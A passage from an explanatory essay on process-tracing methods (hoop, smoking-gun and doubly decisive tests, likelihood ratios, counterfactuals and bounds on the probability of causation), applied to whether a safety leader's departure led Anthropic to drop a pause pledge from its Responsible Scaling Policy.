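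The calculation also compares the causal claim with only one rival explanation. A common cause or anticipation could put the departure and the revision just as close together. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kama v. Mayorkas* (2024), a government employee lost his job 56 days after his last discrimination complaint. The judges held that the gap was not enough by itself to show that the official reason was a pretext. They noted that the dismissal also came close in time to his failure to cooperate, a competing explanation.

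Courts often learn more from what the decision-maker knew than from timing. Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm, advises employers to establish when that person learned of the complaint, because someone who didn't know about it can't have been retaliating. Similarly, if the executive who approved a safety framework's new text didn't know that the safety leader was leaving, the executive wasn't taking advantage of the departure. But the executive might still have approved a weaker clause because the leader hadn't raised the usual objection.

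## Four tests, and the evidence that would pass them

An investigator can usually learn more from what people knew, wrote and objected to than from how close two events were in time. How much more depends on whether each piece of evidence must exist if the explanation is true, and whether it would exist anyway if the explanation were false.

### Two questions, four tests

The four tests come from Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Van Evera calls a prediction certain if it has to come true when the explanation is right, and unique if no other known explanation makes it. Each test combines the two properties differently:

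- A hoop test is a search for evidence that the explanation must leave but that might well exist anyway. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the killing is innocent, but being in the state doesn't make anyone guilty.
- A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false, though a true explanation often doesn't leave it either. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but plenty of murderers avoid being seen.
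- A doubly decisive test is a search for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true and almost never exists otherwise. Film from a bank's security camera can convict the robbers or clear the innocent.
- A straw-in-the-wind test is a search for evidence that is only somewhat more likely if the explanation is true. If Hitler ordered the Holocaust, we would probably expect to find a written order. Nobody has found one, yet historians agree that he gave the order.

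The next table gives each test an invented pair of probabilities. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for finding the evidence. To get the ratio for not finding it, we subtract both probabilities from 100% and divide again. For the hoop test, that is 5% divided by 40%, or 0.125. The last two columns show the updated probability of an explanation that started with a 50% chance of being true.

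| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | 50% becomes, if found | 50% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.125 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 | 95% | 45% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% | 40% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

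With these figures, a true explanation fails the smoking-gun test four times out of five. Passing is still strong evidence, because a false explanation passes only one time in a hundred.

In an appendix to Bennett and Checkel's book, Bennett illustrates the difference with Tannenwald's study of the nuclear taboo. If a taboo kept American officials from using nuclear weapons, someone should have raised moral objections when they discussed using them. That is a hoop test, and in Bennett's illustration passing it raises the probability of the taboo explanation only from 40% to 46%, because officials might voice moral objections for show. The smoking gun would be complaints from officials who wanted to use the weapons that such objections got in their way. They would seldom admit this, but they would have even less reason to make it up. Tannenwald found complaints of this kind, which would raise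 the probability from 40% to 73%. The equivalent at an AI company would be an executive complaining in writing that the head of safety keeps blocking a change.

That illustration assumes a 20% chance of finding the complaints if the taboo existed and 5% if it didn't, for a ratio of 4. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider this too weak for a smoking gun and suggest a ratio of about 1,000 for decisive evidence. By that standard, none of the tests in the table is decisive. A message that turns up 20% of the time when an explanation is true would have to turn up only 1 time in 5,000 when the explanation is false. Few messages about a policy clause would be that rare, because people joke, boast and misjudge their colleagues' motives.

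Fairfield and Charman would also stop naming the tests, because evidence differs in degree, not in type. *A set theoretic approach to Bayesian process tracing* keeps the names but treats the tests as zones in a continuous space. The names are most useful before a search, when an investigator is deciding which documents to ask for. Once the investigator has the evidence, its likelihood ratio matters more than the name of the test it fits.

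### Evidence that a departure caused a revision

The claim to test here is that a company dropped a clause because its safety leader left, and would otherwise have kept it.

| Test | Evidence | If the investigator finds it | If a thorough search doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The leader had influence over the clause | The claim survives | The departure removed no obstacle |
| Hoop | The clause was still in the draft, or still in dispute, when the leader decided to leave | The claim survives | The company had already settled the matter |
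| Hoop | Nobody with equal authority defended the clause afterwards | The claim survives | The company overruled an equally strong objection, so it would probably have overruled the leader's |
| Smoking gun | A message in which a drafter or executive writes that the clause can go now that the leader has gone | Strong support | Little change, because people seldom write this down |
| Smoking gun | A recorded objection that blocked the change until the exit | Strong support | Little change if the leader usually objected in person |
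| Straw in the wind | The revision came out within three months of the departure | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Straw in the wind | The leader's post stayed empty while the drafters finished | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Doubly decisive | A full draft history with minutes, in which the clause survives until the exit and the approvers then drop it because nobody objects | The claim is nearly certain | The claim is nearly ruled out, provided the history is complete |

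A job title like Sharma's, head of safeguards research, is poor evidence of influence over a pledge to pause. Comments on drafts, invitations to drafting meetings and a list of who had to approve changes would be better evidence.

The second hoop test includes clauses "still in dispute" because a draft can change back. Suppose the drafters cut the clause in January and the leader had a good chance of getting it restored, but left in February. The departure could still have made the difference, even though the clause was already missing from the draft. The claim fails this test only if the approvers had made up their minds before the leader decided to leave. The claim that Sharma's departure started Anthropic's rewrite failed a similar test on the dates alone.

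If executives waited for the leader to go before changing the policy, the executive who approved the new text must have known about the departure. Whether that executive knew is therefore a hoop test, but only for this narrower claim.

A recorded objection is a smoking gun only if the record also shows that the objection worked, since safety leaders object to many things and companies often overrule them. For example, the drafters might have deleted the clause in October, put it back after the leader objected, and deleted it again a week after the leader left.

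A draft history is doubly decisive only if it is complete. Company lawyers may edit minutes, and two executives can settle a clause in a conversation that leaves no record. If the history shows when the clause was deleted but not why, the investigator still has to find the reason.

How the evidence reached the investigator also matters. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular source made a statement, and then asking how likely the source was to make it under each explanation. Suppose a former employee says that a drafter sent the message about the clause being safe to delete, but nobody can produce the message. Suppose this person would always report such a message if it existed, and would invent or misremember one 5% of the time if it didn't. With the smoking-gun figures from the first table, the chance of hearing this story is 24% if the departure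 caused the change and 6% if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 4.

An investigator can't answer the second question, whether the evidence would exist anyway, without specifying what else might have happened. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the other possible killer is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, and much stronger evidence if the other possible killer is a stranger.

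The same is true of the clause that was still in the draft when the leader left. Suppose the chance of its still being there is 95% if the departure caused the change. Under anticipation, the approvers had already signalled that they would agree to the change, so the chance might be only 20%, for a ratio of 4.8. If a competitor's launch after the exit prompted the change instead, the clause would almost certainly still have been there, say with a 90% chance. The ratio is then 1.1, so the clause's presence hardly helps to decide between the departure and the competitor's launch.

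### The same tests for two rivals

Investigators who test only whether the departure caused the policy change will tend to miss evidence for other explanations, so common cause and anticipation need separate tests.

| Test | Common cause: one decision drove the leader out and removed the clause | Anticipation: the leader left because the revision was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Executives changed course before the leader decided to leave and before they settled the text | The leader knew of the planned change before deciding to leave |
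| Smoking gun | A memo that orders both a cut to the leader's team and the removal of the clause | A message from before the resignation in which the leader tells a friend that the draft is the reason for leaving |
| Straw in the wind | Other safety teams lost staff or money in the same months | A farewell letter that complains of pressure without naming the policy |
| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes that show executives making both decisions for the same reason | The leader's complete messages and notes from the weeks before giving notice, showing that the draft prompted the decision |

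An outsider without access to company records can test anticipation more easily than a common cause, because the leader holds most of the evidence for anticipation and can be asked for it, while the company holds most of the evidence for a common cause. A message from the leader needs to date from before the resignation, because people who leave a company have reasons to remember a principled motive afterwards.

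A vague farewell letter like Sharma's is a straw in favor of anticipation over coincidence, though not over a common cause.

### What makes a test hard

Passing a hoop test supports an explanation in proportion to how rare the required evidence is, even though passing is usually thought to prove little, according to *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012). One example is the claim that women had high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they did, many of them should have been able to read and should have lived fairly long lives. Kerala's good figures on both counts supported the claim because such figures were unusual in India at the time.

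For AI companies, the difficulty of the second hoop test depends on when the leader left. Suppose a rewrite takes 50 weeks, and the drafters are equally likely to remove the clause in any week, for reasons unrelated to the leader. If the leader leaves after week 10, the clause has an 80% chance of remaining at that point, and passing the test gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If the leader leaves after week 48, the chance is 4% and the ratio is 24, which is higher than the ratio for the smoking-gun test in the first table.

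The second case resembles Anthropic's, where the rewrite took about a year and Sharma left two weeks before it ended. But committees often leave disputed clauses until last. If half of all such removals happen in the final two weeks, the ratio drops from 24 to 1.9. An investigator who found the pledge in a draft from early February would therefore need to know how Anthropic normally settles its policies before treating the draft as strong evidence.

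Conversely, Mahoney argues that failing to find a smoking gun counts against an explanation if that kind of evidence is common. Severe undernutrition would have been a smoking gun for the claim that people in Kerala ate too little. It was widespread in India, so its relative rarity in Kerala counted heavily against the claim.

An investigator's access affects this too. Bennett breaks down the chance of finding evidence into the chance that the process left a record, the chance that people kept it, and the effort the researcher put into finding it. The 20% for the smoking-gun message could be a 50% chance that somebody wrote it, an 80% chance that it survived and a 50% chance that the investigator would find it. If a lawsuit gives the investigator nearly all the company's messages, the last figure might rise to 95%. The chance of finding the message would then be 38% if the departure caused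 the change and about 2% if it didn't. The ratio for finding nothing would fall from 0.81 to 0.63. An outsider with no access has a ratio of 1, because finding nothing was certain either way.

Mahoney also explains that each test combines a fact about the case with a generalization, and is only as strong as that generalization. For example, a leader's objection to a change in October is strong evidence only if that person's objections usually stopped changes. If they did so half the time, the objection passes only a straw-in-the-wind test.

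Generalizations can also be linked. In Mahoney's account, the sociologist Barrington Moore argued that England could not have become a democracy without the enclosure of common land. This conclusion follows if two claims are right. The first is that enclosure was necessary to break up the traditional peasantry. The second, which Moore based on comparisons with countries such as Germany, Russia and China, is that no country with a powerful traditional peasantry became a democracy in that period.

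For a safety framework, the first step might be that the leader would have kept objecting if they had stayed, and the second might be that the board never approved a change over that leader's objection. Together they imply that the company would have kept the clause. Each step is easier to check than the whole claim, and the second can be checked by looking through earlier board decisions. But the conclusion is less certain than either step, because it depends on both.

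### Unique evidence and contradictory evidence

Political scientists usually describe a doubly decisive test as one that confirms an explanation and eliminates all its rivals. Rohlfing (2014), in *Comparative Hypothesis Testing Via Process Tracing*, objects that this confuses unique predictions, which only one explanation makes, with contradictory predictions, which can't both come true. Evidence for a unique prediction supports the explanation that makes it, but refutes a rival only if the rival predicts something incompatible.

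Rohlfing's main example is Daniel Ziblatt's study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany. Fraud was more common where a few people owned most of the land. Landowners might have taken over the local administration that ran the elections, or they might have threatened the people who depended on them. Only the first explanation predicts landowners in charge of local government. But finding them there doesn't rule out threats, because they could have done both.

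In a study of trade negotiations, by contrast, governments would accept any agreement that benefited them under one theory, but cared about gaining more than other countries under another. A government can't do both, so evidence for one theory was evidence against the other. Rohlfing lists ten ways two hypotheses can be related and finds that only four allow a doubly decisive test in the usual sense.

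The message about the clause being safe to delete is the same kind of evidence as the landowners in local government. Only the departure explanation predicts it, but it is compatible with the competition explanation, because competitors may be the reason the executives wanted to delete the clause. A signed decision from December to delete the clause, by contrast, would contradict the claim that a February resignation caused the deletion.

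A leader who resigned because of a draft may also have been the last person blocking it. The message to a friend, listed in the table of rivals, would be excellent evidence of why the leader left, but it would not show that the company could have removed the clause if the leader had stayed.

Rohlfing proposes a third question, whether the explanations make mutually exclusive predictions. Mahoney similarly treats a doubly decisive test as several tests that share one piece of evidence, so the investigator has to test each explanation separately. In practice, this means filling in a likelihood ratio for each rival instead of assuming that evidence for one explanation counts against the rest. It also helps to word the explanations so that they exclude one another, as Bennett and colleagues recommend. The message then counts strongly against the explanation that competition alone ended the pledge,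 but not against the explanation that both causes were needed.

### Common errors

Investigators can too easily choose which test a piece of evidence belongs to after seeing it. Suppose one finds a note, written a week after a safety leader left, in which an executive says "we can finally finish this". An executive might well write that at the end of any year-long rewrite, so the note is weaker evidence than the smoking gun it resembles. If the chance of such a note is 40% when the departure caused the change and 30% when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which makes the note a straw in the wind.

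For decades, historians have had a similar dispute over a belligerent meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II held with German military leaders in December 1912. Some consider it a smoking gun for a plot to start a major war. Critics reply, as Van Evera recounts, that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean. Both sides accept that the meeting took place but disagree about how likely it would have been without a plot.

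People can also dismiss a hoop test after their explanation fails it. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. When others point out that no diary, letter or official record mentions a conspiracy, they answer that good conspirators don't leave records. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if they had said so before anyone searched the records.

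The obvious remedy is to write down both probabilities for each piece of evidence before looking for it. People who favor different explanations can do this together, since Bennett thinks they may be able to agree in advance on which explanation a finding would support, even if they can't agree on how strongly. Some of the best evidence will still turn up by accident, and Mahoney argues that researchers can draw strong conclusions from it, as detectives do. The investigator could then ask someone who favors a rival explanation to estimate how likely that evidence would be if the rival were true.

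A second error is to treat passing a hoop test as proof. An article might show that a departed leader helped write a framework and defended the clause that was later removed, and so convince readers that the departure caused the change. But anyone else who defended the clause and then left would also pass this test. With the figures in the first table, passing a hoop test raises an explanation's probability from 20% to only 28%.

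The evidence on each side should also be weighed rather than counted, as Leibniz said in a remark that Fairfield and Charman quote. With the ratios in the first table, one failed hoop test outweighs three independent straw-in-the-wind tests. Straw-in-the-wind evidence is often not independent, and a second item that follows entirely from the first adds no weight.

Counting misleads most when an item on the list favors a rival explanation. Bennett gives the example of a murder with two equally likely suspects. One is a trained killer who owns ten weapons, including a gun, and is equally likely to use any of them. The other is a jealous lover who could have used only a gun or a knife, with equal probability. The victim turns out to have been shot. That is consistent with the trained killer's guilt, but it lowers the probability that he did it from one in two to one in six, because the lover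 was five times as likely to use a gun.

In the same way, an angry resignation letter can count against the claim that the departure caused the revision, even though many people would list it as evidence for the claim. The letter fits the claim because a leader who cared that much might well have been defending the clause, but leaders who have just read a draft they hate are especially likely to be angry. Suppose the chance of such a letter is 30% if the departure caused the revision and 60% under anticipation. The letter then halves the odds that the departure caused the revision rather than the other way round.

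## Asking what would have happened had the person stayed

An investigator could confirm all five steps in the chain from a departure to a weakened clause and still be wrong about the cause. The minutes might document every step even though the executives had already decided to overrule the leader at the next meeting. In that case, the departure let them avoid an argument, but they would have weakened the clause even if the leader had stayed.

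In 2015 the philosopher Rosa Runhardt made this a general objection to process tracing, in *Evidence for Causal Mechanisms in Social Science*. Process tracers look for evidence that each intermediate event took place. Runhardt argues that they also need evidence that each event depended on the one before, meaning that preventing the earlier event would have prevented the later one.

*Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) recounts one of Runhardt's examples, Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War. Foreign insurgents arrived, schools and training camps opened, and fighters began to use radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Bakke showed that the camps existed but did not look for evidence of what the fighters would have done if the foreigners had never come or had never built the camps. According to Runhardt, the study therefore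 does not show that the camps caused the change in tactics.

Runhardt proposes finding similar conflicts without foreign insurgents and seeing which tactics the fighters used there. For a departure, that would mean finding a similar company whose safety leader stayed. Wang replies that political events differ in so many ways that a critic can nearly always point to another difference that might matter. In *Concrete Counterfactual Tests for Process Tracing* (2024), Runhardt later restated causal claims as claims about hypothetical interventions and proposed three steps for testing them.

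Wang accepts that investigators must test the links as well as the events, but denies that only other cases can supply the evidence. Some can come from the company's own history. If drafters restored a clause when the leader objected and deleted it again after the leader left, investigators can compare the same company's decisions with and without the objection. Few records will allow that comparison, so investigators usually have to reason about what people would have done.

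### Rules for imagining the alternative

Political scientists including James Fearon, Philip Tetlock, Aaron Belkin and Jack Levy have developed rules for keeping counterfactuals credible. An investigator should change as little of the real history as possible, have people do only what they could plausibly have done, and trace the consequences one at a time to the outcome.

For Anthropic, the smallest useful change is to suppose that Mrinank Sharma was still head of safeguards research at the end of February 2026, with the same views and influence, and that the company had the same competitors and test results. Supposing that Anthropic had also given him a board seat would change too much. It might show that a director could have saved the pledge to pause, but the question is whether the departure of a research head led Anthropic to drop it.

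Imagining that Sharma stayed also requires a reason for staying, and a poorly chosen reason can determine the answer in advance. Wang, drawing on the philosopher Julian Reiss, explains that historians like to give a counterfactual a realistic backstory, so they change an event by changing its causes. If those causes also affected the outcome by another route, the outcome changes too, and the historian may wrongly attribute that change to the event.

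We could imagine that Sharma stayed because Anthropic had abandoned its plan to drop the pledge. The pledge would then survive, but it would be a mistake to credit his staying. This mistake is especially easy to make if a common cause produced both the departure and the revision. It is safer to imagine a reason for staying that could not have affected the framework, such as Sharma putting off studying poetry for a year.

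The counterfactual is harder to define if the leader resigned because of a draft of the new policy. A version of the leader who read the same draft and stayed would have to differ in some way. Perhaps they minded the change less, in which case they would also have fought it less. An investigator should therefore specify whether the imagined leader stays and objects or stays and keeps quiet, because only objecting could have protected the clause. The leader's past behavior is the best guide to which was more likely.

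Tracing the consequences usually shows that a departure is more likely to have changed a date than the final result. The claim about Anthropic was that if Sharma had stayed, the company would have kept the pledge until at least the end of 2026. Preventing the change in February would not have been enough, because executives could have proposed it again every month after that. Even if he had an 80% chance of winning the argument each month, independently of the other months, he would have an 80% chance of delaying the change by at least a month but only an 11% chance of winning ten times in a row.

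### Who could have stopped the change

The company's rules limit what a leader could have done by staying. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic still listed this version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

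The board therefore has to consult the trust about a change to the policy, but does not need its consent. The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. GovAI describes a similar requirement in version 3.0.

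An investigator should check the procedure in force when the company made the decision, which for version 3.0 is the one in version 2.2. The central requirement dates from 2023, when Anthropic announced the first version and said that the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust.

The head of safeguards research has no vote in this procedure, so Sharma could have saved the pledge by staying only if he had persuaded someone with a vote. The counterfactual is therefore mainly about how the chief executive, the officer and the directors would have responded to him.

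A leader without a vote can still have influence, and the table lists some ways to use it.

| What the leader could do | What it might stop | Evidence it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer not to support the proposal | The whole change, if the chief executive cannot propose it alone | A proposal that executives circulated and then withdrew |
| Take the objection to directors or trustees | The change, or its approval at a particular meeting | Board papers, or questions from trustees during the consultation |
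| Refuse to endorse a technical claim that the new wording depends on | A clause in the leader's own field | Comments on drafts, or an assessment that the leader would not sign |
| Ask for more tests or more time | Publication on the planned date | Missed deadlines and rescheduled meetings |
| Threaten to resign or to criticize the change in public | Any change that executives want less than they want to avoid the resignation | Probably little, since people tend to make such threats in person |

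The wording suggests that the chief executive and the officer must propose a change together, but it doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If both must agree, an officer who opposes a change can keep it from reaching the board. That officer's departure would then remove a veto. It might also delay other revisions, because the company would need a new officer before anyone could propose them.

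Version 3.4 gives other employees some formal ways to raise concerns, but its governance section contains no procedure for them to contest a change to the policy. Experts inside the company can criticize a draft risk report, and their feedback goes to the chief executive and the officer, and later to the board and the trust. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. A leader like Sharma who wanted the company to keep a clause would have had to rely mostly on informal influence, which leaves fewer records.

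The threat in the last row of the table can work even if nobody makes it, because executives may keep a clause for years if they expect somebody to resign over its removal. Once that person has resigned, for whatever reason, the threat is gone.

### When the clause would have gone anyway

Even a correct answer about what would have happened can mislead. A company might keep a clause only as long as the head of safety and the head of security both defend it. Both resign on a Friday, and the drafters remove the clause on Monday. If either had stayed, the clause would still have been removed, because the other had left. Judged one at a time, neither resignation made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that the resignations had nothing to do with the removal.

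Philosophers call this overdetermination because two causes are present and each is enough by itself. The usual remedy is to ask what would have happened without either one. If neither person had resigned, the clause would have stayed.

Pre-emption is slightly different, because only one of the causes takes effect. Suppose only the head of safety defends the clause. The head of safety resigns in March, and the drafters remove the clause in April. If the head of safety had still been objecting in May, the executives planned to move them to another post and remove the clause in June. The resignation caused the removal in April, even though the clause would have been removed in June anyway.

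Wang cites the philosopher Rellihan's argument that pre-emption is pervasive in social life, because people who want something look for another way to get it when the first is blocked. Executives who want to remove a clause are a good example. Even if evidence shows that they would eventually have succeeded had the leader stayed, the departure may still have played a part in how they did succeed.

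The practical solution is to report both how the clause came to be removed and how long it would otherwise have lasted. In the example, the resignation made it possible to remove the clause in April, and the clause would have lasted two more months if the head of safety had stayed.

### What different causes leave in the text

Different causes of the same kind of outcome tend to give it different features. Wang's own proposal is to work out which features each possible cause should produce and compare them with those of the actual outcome. An investigator can do this without knowing whether the clause would have survived.

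The idea comes partly from the philosopher David Lewis, who described causation as a pattern in which changing the cause changes the effect. Suppose Billy breaks a bottle with a rock. If he had thrown the rock a second later, the bottle would have shattered a second later, and if he had thrown it harder, the bottle would have shattered differently. When and how the bottle shatters is therefore evidence about the throw. Likewise, if a departure shaped a framework, its details should reflect who left and when.

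Wang illustrates the method with Vesla Weaver's study of harsh American crime laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a way to regain control of racial policy. Two rival explanations were that they were responding to rising crime or to public resentment of the civil rights movement. Weaver used three kinds of features to decide between them:

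- **Content.** Between 1965 and 1969, legislators introduced nearly 100 bills directed at rioting, although crime was rising fastest in rural areas and the biggest increase was in property crime. They also rewrote a 1968 law so that federal money for policing went to state governments instead of directly to cities. Voters angry about unrest would hardly have known or cared about that distinction.
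- **Timing.** Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before it became a major political issue. The public showed little concern about it until 1966, after the first bills.
- **The people involved.** The politicians who pushed for the laws were largely the same ones who had defended segregation.

The same three features can help with a safety framework. If a departure removed an obstacle to weakening the framework, the weakened clauses should mostly be ones the leader knew about, cared about and had some influence over. Clauses outside the leader's field should have changed about as much as they would have had the leader stayed, so they can serve as a comparison within the same document.

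An invented example shows how strong this evidence could be. A framework has 20 clauses, five of them in the departed leader's field. A revision weakens four of those five but only three of the other 15. If the company had picked the seven clauses to weaken at random, at least four would be in the leader's field only about 3% of the time. The true probability would be higher, and the evidence weaker, because drafters often change related clauses together, so the four changes may amount to a single decision.

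If Sharma's absence had shaped version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, we would expect weaker rules on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic instead kept those safeguards and weakened clauses further from his work, such as the one on pausing. In a change closer to his field, Anthropic now only recommended a written safety case for models that can automate AI research. The content as a whole is moderate evidence against the claim that his departure shaped the text, although he may have had influence outside his field.

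Timing would be more informative if we had drafts showing which clauses were still open when Sharma decided to leave. Knowing who pushed for the change is less useful here than in Weaver's study. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, which fits equally well whether or not Sharma had been an obstacle to it.

The features of a policy change can help to distinguish the effect of a departure from that of competition or a routine review, but often not from that of a common cause behind both the departure and the change. For example, executives who lose interest in safeguards might cut the safeguards team's budget, prompting its leader to leave, and also weaken the policy's clauses on safeguards. The changes would then be concentrated in the leader's field, as they would be if the departure had caused them.

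Each prediction also depends on background assumptions, such as which clauses belonged to the leader's field. An investigator should settle these before reading the revision. Wang offers the approach as a partial solution and acknowledges that some features require interpretation. People can disagree about whether a law was "designed for racial control", because that depends on what its drafters intended, and they can also disagree about whether a reworded clause is weaker.

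Wang also describes a method for testing a causal link used by Kaas, Cecchini and Beach, who draw on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. They start from a general tendency in how people respond to one another, then check whether the conditions it needs were present and whether anything was there to block it. For a framework, the tendency might be that drafters adopt the wording executives prefer if nobody with enough standing raises an objection. This would require that executives wanted the clause removed and that the drafters knew it. A second defender of the clause, or a law requiring it, could have blocked the tendency. If the conditions were present and nothing blocked it, there is reason to believe that the missing objection mattered, but that conclusion depends on the tendency being reliable.

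### How far confirmed steps can raise the probability

Runhardt's objection can also be stated mathematically, which shows how much an investigator can learn by confirming steps. In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) study the probability of causation. Given that a cause and an outcome both occurred, this is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. They begin with a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds, and ask whether Ann, who took it and is healthy, is healthy because of it.

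We can apply their numbers to departures. Suppose that companies remove a certain clause after two thirds of departures, and in one third of comparable periods without a departure. One company has lost its safety leader and removed the clause. How likely is it that the company would have kept the clause had the leader stayed?

Each company must be one of four kinds. Let *a* be the share that would remove the clause whether or not the leader left, *c* the share that would remove it only if the leader left, *p* the share that would remove it only if the leader stayed, and *n* the share that would keep it either way. The two known figures give two equations:

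- After a departure, the clause goes at the first two kinds of company, so *a* + *c* = 2/3.
- Without a departure, it goes at the first and third kinds, so *a* + *p* = 1/3.

The probability of causation is the share of removals after a departure that the departure caused, which is *c*/(*a* + *c*). Since *p* can't be negative, the second equation means that *a* is at most 1/3. Then *c* is at least 1/3, and the probability of causation is at least (1/3)/(2/3), or 50%. But *a* could also be zero, in which case *c* is 2/3 and the probability is 100%.

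More data of the same kind can't narrow this range. Suppose six companies lost their safety leaders and four of them removed the clause. It may be that two of the four would have removed it anyway and the departure caused the other two removals. Or the departure may have caused all four removals and prevented removal at the remaining two companies. In both cases, the removal rate is four in six when the leader leaves and two in six when the leader stays, so observing more companies wouldn't show which is true.

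If *p*₁ is the rate of the outcome with the cause and *p*₀ the rate without it, the minimum probability of causation is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. This equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. The maximum is (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁, or 100% if that is smaller. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) applies the formula for the minimum to an example in which 30% of people who take a drug die, compared with 12% of those who don't. The risk ratio is 2.5, so if a person took the drug and died, there is at least a 60% chance that the drug caused the death. Any risk ratio above 2 puts the probability above 50%, which civil courts often treat as enough for legal responsibility. A ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is below 50%, because 1 − 1/RR is only the minimum.

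In the 2019 paper, Dawid and colleagues show that confirming the steps in between often adds little. They first consider a uniform chain, in which each step affects the chance of the next to the same degree. With one intermediate step, each of the two links has to raise the chance of the next event from 21% to 79% to produce the overall figures of one third and two thirds. By the formula, the probability that each link was causal is at least 1 − 21/79, or about 73%. The departure caused the removal only if both links were causal, so the minimum for the whole chain is 73% of 73%, or about 54%.

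| What the investigator knows | Lowest probability of causation | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the leader left and the clause went | 50% | 100% |
| One intermediate step happened, in a uniform chain | 54% | 100% |
| Four intermediate steps happened, in a uniform chain | 56% | 100% |
| Any number of intermediate steps happened, in a uniform chain | 58% | 100% |
| One well-placed step happened | 67% | 67% |
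| That well-placed step did not happen | 0% | 0% |

Adding steps makes each link more certain, but the investigator then has to multiply the probabilities of more links. The minimum therefore never rises above the square root of 1/3, about 58%, even with perfect evidence of infinitely many steps.

A single step can do better if it can happen only because of the cause and always produces the outcome. In the hypothetical, the leader's right to block changes might pass to an executive who wants the clause removed. This transfer can happen only if the leader leaves, follows half of all departures, and always leads to the clause's removal. Without the transfer, the clause is removed one third of the time. The removal rates are again two thirds when the leader leaves and one third when the leader stays.

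If the investigator finds that the right passed to such an executive, the departure certainly caused that step. The only remaining doubt is whether the clause would have been dropped anyway, as happens one third of the time, so the probability of causation is exactly two thirds. With these overall figures, no evidence about intermediate steps can establish a higher minimum. If the right did not pass, the probability is zero, because the departure had no other way to affect the clause.

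The same negative finding is less conclusive in a uniform chain. A missing step lowers the minimum to zero but, with these figures, leaves the maximum at 100%, because it is mathematically possible that the departure prevented the step and that the step's absence led to the removal. An investigator who can rule that out in a particular case can treat the missing step as a failed hoop test.

It also matters which step the investigator checks. Dawid and colleagues describe a row of 121 dominoes in which the fall of each raises the chance that the next will fall from 0.5% to 99.5%. If the first and last have both fallen, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46%. Learning that the second domino fell hardly changes this, because we expected it to fall. Learning that the middle one fell raises the minimum to just over 50%. Likewise, confirming that a leader who resigned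 stopped attending drafting meetings adds little. The investigator's time is better spent finding out whether anyone else defended the clause, which is much less certain beforehand.

### Conditions that the calculation needs

These results depend on assumptions that would be hard to defend for AI companies. The most important is no confounding, which means that companies that lost a leader would have been just as likely to remove the clause as other companies if the leader had stayed.

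A common cause violates this assumption. Suppose companies that are changing course always remove the clause and other companies never do, whether or not anyone leaves. If two thirds of departures and one third of periods without a departure occur at companies that are changing course, the removal rates are again two thirds and one third. The formula would still give a minimum of 50%, but the true probability of causation would be zero.

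Confounding can also hide an effect. In another example from the 2018 paper, 18% of people who chose to take the drug died, compared with 24% of those who didn't, although an experiment had shown that the drug raised the death rate. Combining the two sets of figures proves that the drug caused the death of everyone who chose to take it and then died. This calculation requires experimental data, which nobody has for AI companies.

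The results for chains also assume that the departure affects the clause only through the listed steps, that no step is confounded, and that the investigator knows how strongly each step affects the next. Nobody knows the strength of these effects, because only twelve companies have published frameworks. The company under study would also have to resemble the companies the estimates came from.

If departures never protect a clause, *p* is zero and the probability of causation equals its minimum, which is 50% in the hypothetical. But a departure might protect a clause, because a leader who resigns publicly over a draft could embarrass a company into keeping a clause it had planned to drop.

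The calculations can still guide the search for evidence. Dawid and colleagues conclude that investigators usually gain more by learning under what conditions a cause has an effect than by confirming intermediate steps. For a departure, one such condition is the leader's power. Suppose half of all safety leaders can block changes to a framework. Their companies drop the clause after five sixths of departures, compared with one sixth of periods without one. The other companies drop it half the time either way. Averaged over all companies, the rates are still two thirds and one third. But for a company whose leader could block changes, the probability of causation is at least 80%, above the 58% that an endless series of confirmed steps would give. Finding out who could actually stop a revision may therefore be more useful than reconstructing every meeting that led to it.

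Dawid and colleagues also conclude that information about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but, in general, not smoking-gun tests. Smoking guns are still possible, because some evidence bears directly on whether the outcome depended on the cause. If an executive had written in January, "We would drop this clause tomorrow if the head of safety weren't here", the message would be evidence of what the company would have done with and without the head of safety, rather than a step in the chain. This is the kind of evidence Runhardt wants investigators to find. They would still need to ask whether the executive was right, and whether the head of safety would have kept objecting.

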